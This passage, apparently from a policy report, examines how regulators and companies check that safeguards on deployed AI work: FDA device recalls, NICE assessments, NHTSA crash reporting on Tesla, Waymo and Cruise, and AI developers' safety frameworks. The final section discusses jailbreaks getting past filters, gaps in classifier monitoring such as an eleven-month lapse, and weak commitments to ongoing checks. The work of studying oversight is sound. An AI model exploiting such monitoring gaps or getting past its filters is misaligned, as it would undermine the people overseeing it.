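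The link with clinical validation is less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, and companies recalled 43 of them. They estimated the risk of recall for a typical device, a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

| Clinical study | Devices | Share recalled | Estimated one-year risk for a typical device (95% interval) |
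|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The raw recall rate is three times as high for devices without a clinical study, but their estimated risk is only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The estimated difference is smaller partly because the statistical model shrinks weak effects and partly because other features of a device matter more. For example, companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. A missing clinical study is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but neither analysis shows that doing the study would have prevented the recall.

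Lee and colleagues found an even stronger association between recalls and the type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press these companies to launch quickly. Larger companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them, so some of their recalls may reflect good monitoring.

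Some evidence also favours AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other 510(k) devices. These lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer, or that people are less likely to notice and report their failures.

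### Why a wrong prediction seldom becomes a report

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA developed this system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. A doctor can usually see when an implant has broken, so a report about one patient makes sense.

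A wrong prediction is harder to recognise. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a program that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be working, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. MAUDE collects reports of single cases, which can't reveal this kind of error on their own.

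Declining accuracy is just as easy to miss. Suppose a hospital sees 100 cancers a year, and a program overlooks 10 of them in the year it is installed and 20 two years later. Each of the 20 misses looks like the ones everybody expected from the start, and doctors may discover it only months later, when the patient comes back with symptoms or goes to a different hospital. To notice the change, somebody has to collect the eventual diagnoses and compare one year with another.

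A medical AI product can become less accurate even if the program hasn't changed. The hospital may have begun to treat a different mix of patients (*covariate shift*), or the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease may have changed (*concept drift*). Neither change counts as an adverse event. An unhelpful tool doesn't count as one either, and doctors will probably ignore it and have no reason to file a report.

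Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, and many of those about the glucose monitor concerned user errors, such as using an expired test strip. The date of the event was missing from 32% of reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the location was missing from all of them. The database classified two events as deaths, but the written descriptions did not indicate that the device was involved in either. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert.

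These counts have no denominator, so they cannot be used to rank products by safety. The glucose monitor's manufacturer may simply be more conscientious about reporting. An absence of reports is also weak evidence that a product is safe. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching entry in either MAUDE or the safety notices they collected from 18 European countries.

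Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes in how and where hospitals use a device, and on its performance overall and for different patient groups. These reports would at least measure the right things, but they would cost more than the present system because hospitals would have to send manufacturers patients' eventual diagnoses.

### The TruDi reports

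The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. By then TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to the 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. At least ten patients were hurt, according to MedBound Times.

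Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations sued. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* quotes one complaint, which calls TruDi "arguably safer" before the company added AI. Another allegation is that Acclarent knew the AI could give inconsistent and inaccurate results. Acclarent denied the allegations, saying it had only distributed TruDi, not designed or manufactured it. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* quotes the company as saying there is "no credible evidence" that the AI caused injuries.

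Integra is right that the reports don't prove the AI caused the problems. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but surgeons may also have used TruDi in many more operations. News of an injury or a lawsuit prompts people to report problems they would once have ignored. The company may have changed other parts of the system in the same period, and surgeons sometimes damage an artery in sinus operations without AI. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cautions that the reports are also incomplete.

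The same facts do not rule out the AI as the cause either. A ninefold rise warrants an investigation, and the companies are much better placed than the public to conduct it. They could use sales and service records to estimate how many operations surgeons performed with each version, and therefore whether reports per operation went up. If the system keeps recordings, engineers could also run the same operations through the old and new software to check which placed the instruments more accurately, which would be far better evidence than another 100 reports.

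### What the FDA did in 2025 and 2026

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use. It particularly wanted methods for detecting *performance drift*, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA followed with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes monitoring after approval. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It sorts devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong output could do, which would be a sensible way to decide which need the most monitoring.

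The agency has also begun to pay for monitoring. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, and counts over 1,600 authorised AI devices that no central system tracks. In November, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop its method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide before buying a device how they will detect a failure and who can take the device offline. A request for comment, a discussion paper and a contract are useful preparation, but none of them requires manufacturers to measure anything.

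### Conditional use in Britain

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth using. Since 2022 it has run *early value assessments*, through which it can recommend a promising product for use while the company gathers the missing evidence. *Early health technology assessment* explains that NICE's committees ask whether it is plausible that such a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and do not have to decide whether it works.

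A NICE assessment takes about six months. For each product it recommends, NICE normally publishes a plan that lists the evidence it still needs. The company has six months to confirm its arrangements for collecting that evidence, must report progress every year, and usually has three years to finish. NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, published in September 2023, applied these terms to software that outlines tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. NICE may withdraw its recommendation if the companies do not comply.

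This is a clear improvement on an approval that treats the evidence as complete, because NICE states what it does not know, who must find out and by when. NICE is also selective. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence* (Leonard, Warttig and Gildea, 2025) reports that 10 of 16 NICE documents on AI restricted it to research.

So far there is little sign of the promised evidence. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), from a University of Exeter group that carries out some of these assessments, counted 21 assessments by May 2025. No product had completed its evidence collection, although most companies still had time, and the first reviews were due in 2026. In May 2026, about four months before the three years were up, NICE's *Awaiting development* still listed AI for radiotherapy outlines among the topics on which work had not begun. *NICE EVALUATIONS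 OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES* (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, November 2026), a review by NICE staff, counted 28 evaluations of AI and other digital products by the early route, but did not report how many recommendations NICE had later confirmed or withdrawn. The oldest deadlines have only just passed, so it is too soon to say that the scheme has failed.

Lovell and colleagues object that NICE sets no quality standards for the data and no clear penalty for collecting them badly, beyond a greater risk of rejection later. Noncompliance has been widespread under similar agreements for drugs. A single round of public funding supported only seven research projects. Companies can also ask NICE for more time. NICE has set no review date for AI that reads chest X-rays. It will look again if new evidence is likely to change its recommendations, so nothing prompts a review if nobody produces that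 evidence.

NICE still uses the route, now called *early use assessment*. In October 2026 it backed temporary NHS use of five AI tools that look for prostate cancer on MRI scans, as pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan welcomes the tools' potential but warns that finding abnormalities on a scan is different from improving patients' health.

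### Does demanding more proof delay useful tools?

Companies reply that proof takes time and that patients go without useful tools in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access and discourage investment. Lovell and colleagues also take the harm of delay seriously. Patients miss the benefits of a working product during the wait, but early use of one that doesn't work takes money from other patients' care, and removing it later can cost even more.

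Suppose a medical AI tool has a 70% chance of preventing 50 deaths a year and a 30% chance of causing 50 a year. Hospitals would use it for up to ten years, and a study could determine in three years whether it prevents or causes deaths.

| Policy | Expected deaths prevented over ten years |
|---|---|
| Wait for the study, then use the tool only if it works | 245 |
| Use the tool at once, and withdraw it after three years if the study is bad | 305 |
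| Use the tool at once, and never finish the study | 200 |

Conditional use is the best policy here if the evidence arrives and the worst if it doesn't. But if the tool were only 40% likely to work, waiting would be better than either kind of early use.

Estimating what patients lose through delay requires knowing how much the tools help them, and those figures mostly do not exist. Lunde found that researchers had evaluated patient outcomes for only three of 1,357 devices. Recalls are a poor substitute for outcome data, because a tool can be useless for years without anyone recalling it.

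The recall data suggest that some extra evidence could be gathered without a long delay. Among the recalled devices that Lee and colleagues studied, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective study and 2.0 for those with a prospective study. This is a rough comparison of 60 devices that may differ in other ways, and recalls do not measure benefit to patients. But it shows no advantage for prospective studies, which are slower, and a company can often do a retrospective study on stored scans without making patients wait years.

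## Did crash data show whether safety fixes for automated cars worked?

Since 2021, the US government has required companies to promptly report serious crashes that involve automated driving. Mandatory reporting is more likely to expose a failed safeguard on the roads than in a hospital, because people usually notice a car crash at once, while a wrong prediction by medical AI can go unnoticed for months.

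Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve the cars before they go on sale. NHTSA investigates defects afterwards and can order a recall. For an automated car, a recall usually means a software update sent over the internet, and the car stays on the road. Letting it stay there is an approval that assumes the update removes the danger.

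### The Standing General Order

NHTSA imposed the reporting duty through its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It first served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers two kinds of technology. *Driver assistance* (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) does the driving itself, in some cars with nobody inside.

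Under the original rules, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). This applied to crashes on public roads if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies reported minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly. The rules were first loosened by giving companies five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

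In 2025 NHTSA extended the five-day reporting deadline to serious crashes, which previously had to be reported within one day. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a tow, and of automated-driving crashes with very little damage. NHTSA said it wanted to reduce the reporting burden and focus on the information most critical to safety. The longer deadline hardly matters to an investigation that lasts years. Losing the tow-only crashes matters more, because minor crashes are common enough to reveal changes that would not show up in the number of deaths.

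Under the order, companies report crashes but not the miles their systems drove, so the reports alone don't give crash rates. Car makers also differ in how much they know about crashes. A Tesla sends the company data after a crash, while another maker may hear of one only when a customer complains or sues, so a brand with better data links will seem to crash more. NHTSA says companies used to classify some driver-assistance systems as automated driving, and vice versa. Reports can also be late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

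### Tesla's two million updates

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. It only assists the driver, so the main safeguard is the driver's attention. Tesla monitored attention by measuring whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but some drivers found this check easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). After the first death, in 2016, NHTSA criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot but closed its investigation without seeking a recall.

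More Teslas then hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021. It covered roughly 1,000 crashes, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. The recall update added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and it could suspend a driver's use of automatic steering if the driver repeatedly failed them, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*.

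On 25 April 2024, 135 days after the recall, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists NHTSA's concerns. Cars with the update had been in 20 crashes of the kinds NHTSA had been investigating, and it knew of these mainly through the Standing General Order. Its preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised doubts about the remedy. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves, and drivers could easily switch it off. Tesla had also released other updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems.

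The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash, but nobody could have expected it to. Determining whether crashes became rarer would also take mileage data, which Tesla has but the order doesn't require it to provide.

NHTSA's tests covered less but were more informative because they directly examined how the update worked. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA obscured the camera that watches the driver and could not find a difference in when warnings began before and after the update. A driver who covers the camera may therefore get no earlier warning than before, but the test doesn't show whether warnings changed for drivers who leave it uncovered.

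Tesla could have produced much better evidence by updating a random half of its cars a few weeks before the rest. There might have been too few crashes to compare, but the cars could also have recorded how long drivers looked away from the road. The drawback would have been that a million drivers waited slightly longer for an update that nobody had yet shown to work.

The official measure of a recall's progress is the share of cars that have received the remedy. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied by the end of 2025, or 98.8%. This confirms that those cars have the safeguard but does not show whether their drivers pay more attention. The query meant to settle this still appears to be open more than two and a half years later. NHTSA continues to receive reports of fatal crashes through the reporting system. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash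 that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Missouri case in which Tesla reported, in a redacted filing, that driver assistance was on.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month in response to what it called "a media report" (Michigan Public, 2025).

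NHTSA could not have learned of the problem through the Standing General Order, because the order covers crashes and these were near misses.

Waymo already knew about the fault, which its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software could treat a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road. Waymo's monitoring picked up a case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Its engineers found the cause in October and wrote a fix, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, when all 3,067 affected cars already had the fix, Waymo decided to formally recall them.

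That was quick, and it suggests that Waymo's internal monitoring was good at finding the fault. But the evidence that the fix had not ended the violations came from the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had installed cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024 to catch violations by human drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the camera company's staff filter the video, district police decide whether each case is a violation, and the car's owner gets a citation in the post. Bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, and the district searched its footage for them only after the Atlanta video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

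On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of term. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), they point out that five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. They demanded that Waymo stop driving during the roughly eight hours a day when buses run. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

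Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before the fix had reached every car. The five violations do show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but the later counts are a better test of whether the fix worked.

| Period | Violations in Austin | Per week of term |
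|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | About 0.9 |
| Mid-January to 25 March 2026 | At least 1 | Unknown |
| April to early November 2026 | No citations, according to Waymo | 0 |

The total of 24 by mid-January comes from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, though other official counts differ by one or two. The weekly rate fell after the fix, but that period included only about five and a half weeks of term. Even if the fix had done nothing, there was about a one-in-six chance that the cameras would record five or fewer violations in that time. The fix may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

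One reason is that the violations had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August software, so at least seven of the first 19 Austin violations were not among them. A violation on 12 January, after the fix, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. A change to how the software predicts traffic would not have corrected that answer.

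In early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but it recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

### Were the cars better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). People often pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

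Those 7,000 passes allow a rough check of the claim. They come to about 195 for each week of term, so Waymo accounted for nearly 0.8% of them before the fix, at 1.5 a week, and nearly 0.5% afterwards, at 0.9 a week. To be better than the average driver, Waymo would need to have a larger share than that of all encounters with stopped school buses. It had about 3,000 cars spread over several cities, and Austin has about a million people, so its share of the city's traffic was probably well below 0.5%. Robotaxis drive for much more of the day than private cars, which narrows the gap, but the claim still looks doubtful for that winter. Waymo could support it by publishing how often its cars meet a stopped bus.

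Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to repeat the violation, but the Waymos "were not learning". Unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it until the company changes the code. A good fix can then correct all of them within days.

### The second federal inquiry

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

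Most of the incidents NHTSA counted could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. The Austin figures sound better because most violations in them came before the fix. NHTSA may know of incidents outside Austin, and it marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

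Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Austin schools were in session for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the original rate the cameras would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. If there were none, then by the rule of three the rate had probably fallen by at least 90%. That would be good evidence that the current software works better, but poor evidence that the November 2025 fix worked, because Waymo kept changing the software afterward. The district could check Waymo's claim against its own footage.

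### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without drivers. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

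Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that Cruise employees had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October, citing misrepresentation by Cruise as one reason. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports under the Standing General Order, for which it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024.

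The missing detail mattered because it showed that a safeguard had caused further injury. The car pulled over after the crash, a response meant to keep a damaged car from blocking traffic. An official who saw only the first part of the video would have seen a car stop after an unavoidable collision, as its designers intended, and would have had no reason to question the safeguard.

### Who had the data and who could act

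| | Tesla | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that raised the doubt | Crash reports from Tesla and NHTSA's tests | The school district's bus cameras | The full video, held by Cruise |
| Time until the doubt surfaced | 135 days from recall to query | About two weeks from the end of the fix to the next reported citation; almost a year to NHTSA's query | 11 days from the crash until the DMV had the video |
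| Who could act | NHTSA, by seeking another recall | NHTSA, by seeking another recall; the district could only ask and send citations | The DMV, by suspending the permits |
| Result | Query apparently still open | Query opened in November 2026 | Suspension 22 days after the crash |

California acted fastest because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Unlike NHTSA, the DMV didn't have to prove a defect and negotiate a remedy, but its decision depended on what the company chose to show it. Austin had independent evidence but almost no power, since Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated cars. Its citations cost $300, so 24 of them would come to $7,200. The NTSB began an investigation in January 2026 and added the 25 March violation, but it can only make recommendations.

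NHTSA had the district's letter within four days of the lawyers sending it, when it emailed Waymo to ask whether the company would pause its service and whether it had put in an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). However, no fixed number of further violations obliged NHTSA to reopen the question. A company or regulator could have written such a trigger into the recall, such as a new review after the third violation by a car with the updated software.

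The evidence also existed partly by luck. The district had bought its cameras to catch human drivers, and a city without such cameras would have had little to check Waymo's account against.

### The case for leaving the cars on the road

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by autumn 2025 and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, according to company figures in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company claims twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

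Waymo's researchers calculate such figures by dividing the number of crashes the company reports under the Standing General Order by its driverless miles. They compare the result with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the streets Waymo's cars use. The order's data alone would not allow this calculation, but Waymo also publishes its mileage. The researchers work for the company, the human crash rate depends on an estimate of how many crashes never reach the police, and there are too few serious crashes to give a precise percentage. The difference is probably too large for these three problems to explain.

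A study with the insurer Swiss Re instead counted insurance claims for which the driver was liable. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26. Insurance claims avoid some of the gaps in police records, but Waymo also took part in this study. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also cites an analysis by the news site Ars Technica, which found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of the crashes Waymo reported.

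Tesla's evidence is weaker. The company reports one crash per six million miles or more on Autopilot, compared with about one per 700,000 miles for US drivers overall. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. The comparison also doesn't show whether the 2023 update helped.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a dangerous fault. Waymo's cars passed stopped buses without causing crashes, so the fault did not appear in the company's crash statistics, and a child could have been killed before it did. The average still matters to what Austin should have asked for, because if Waymo had stopped operating for eight hours a day and its passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, the pause might have caused more injuries than it prevented.

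Waymo has since shown that there are options between a full pause and none. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November it recalled 4,488 after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final fix this time, so it kept the cars off freeways. Waymo could have done the equivalent in Austin by keeping its cars off school bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times until the cameras had gone some weeks without recording a violation.

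## How do AI developers know that their released models' safeguards work?

The cameras on Austin's school buses let outsiders check what Waymo said about its software. Chatbots have no similar outside check. When a chatbot's filter misses something, the evidence is usually a conversation stored on the developer's computers, and the developer decides whether anyone looks at it. For the most capable models, the developer usually also decides whether to release the model at all. Most of what outsiders know about the safeguards therefore comes from the developer's own documents.

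### From a capability finding to a release

The most important of these documents is the safety framework. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It reached version 3.0 in February 2026, and the company has changed some of its thresholds since. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025. They differ in detail, but a release under any of them goes roughly like this:

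1. The company picks a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
2. Staff test whether a new model reaches the threshold.
3. If it does, the company needs safeguards of a certain strength before release.
4. Staff write up the evidence that the safeguards are that strong.
5. Executives decide whether to release the model.

The company can release a model that falls short of the threshold with ordinary safeguards, on the premise that it lacks the capability, but approval of a model that reaches the threshold rests on the premise that its safeguards are strong enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe this as an "if-then" relationship: if a measure of danger passes one threshold, the company must make a measure of the safeguard pass another. They think the company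 should also explain why a safeguard at that level keeps the remaining risk tolerable, and should stop development or release if it can't reach that level.

Companies can describe dangerous capabilities much more precisely than they describe adequate safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. By contrast, the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. If a tester gets past a filter in 3 of 1,000 attempts, it is unclear from that wording whether the filter meets the standard.

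At OpenAI, the evidence goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The company's leaders can decide without the group, and the board can reverse their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided and informed the board.

Both companies also left themselves a way to lower the required safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer already had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. That may be true for any one company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and developers can drop a safeguard without anyone finding that it was unnecessary.

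### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so closing much of the shortfall is technically feasible.

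The scores that bear on safeguards against misuse are mostly worse than the scores for procedure:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Nine of the 12 scored at least 50% |
| A numerical threshold for the safeguard | 10% | None higher |
| Proof that the safeguard meets its threshold | 25% (six companies) | Lower |
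| Outside verification of that proof | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | Almost none, and optional even at these two |
| Monitoring of whether safeguards stay effective | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Six scored 10% or less |
| A promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | All 12 scored zero |

The frameworks are much clearer about who decides than about what that person has to know. No company had committed to a numerical threshold, such as fewer than 1% of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) succeeding.

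The monitoring score is the closest measure of whether anyone checks a safeguard after release. Google DeepMind scored highest on its central criterion, with 75%, for writing that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It did not commit to attacking them at regular intervals to see whether they hold. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted risk, and to review performance "on a reasonable cadence". This is close to an indicator and a trigger, but "a reasonable cadence" could mean weekly or yearly.

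None of these commitments requires continuous measurement. The strongest requirement for evidence about safeguards is at Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff must compile a safeguards report for executives before they make a decision. Companies made stricter commitments to retest what their models can do. Anthropic got full marks for committing to a schedule based on both elapsed time and computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, promised a test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. But a safeguard can weaken even when the model hasn't changed, because attackers share new tricks.

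The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do less than it has publicly promised, or much more. Scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI's researchers based the criteria on a scheme that their organisation had helped to develop. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. These limitations matter little for the finding about monitoring, which concerns what outsiders can hold a company to. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a promise to act "as appropriate" is too vague to be easily violated.

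### Did later versions add regular checks?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz follows the policy's change from version 2.2 to 3.0 and identifies flexibility as the new version's basic principle. Version 3.0 added a roadmap of planned safety work and a recurring Risk Report, in which Anthropic argues for its view of how dangerous its models are. The first report appeared in February 2026, and the second, published in August, covers February to July.

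A report every six months is better than one tied to a model release, because it appears whether or not the company is releasing anything. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and replies. It had not noticed this failure before. The gap concerned existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic then retroactively raised its risk rating for that category, though no higher than "low".

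This counts in favour of periodic review, because Anthropic found the gap and admitted it. But eleven months is a long time for a gap in a filter against weapons to last, and the company's earlier risk rating relied on a false premise. A daily test that sent a few hundred known bad requests through every route into the model would probably have found the gap much sooner. It would cost little to run, because it checks only that the filter exists.

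Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed this among his complaints about the company, along with a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules for models used only inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strictly filtering biology questions and delaying its Mythos model. So the company does sometimes hold a model back, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it is supposed to, as they could under the old policy.

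### METR's review of the August report

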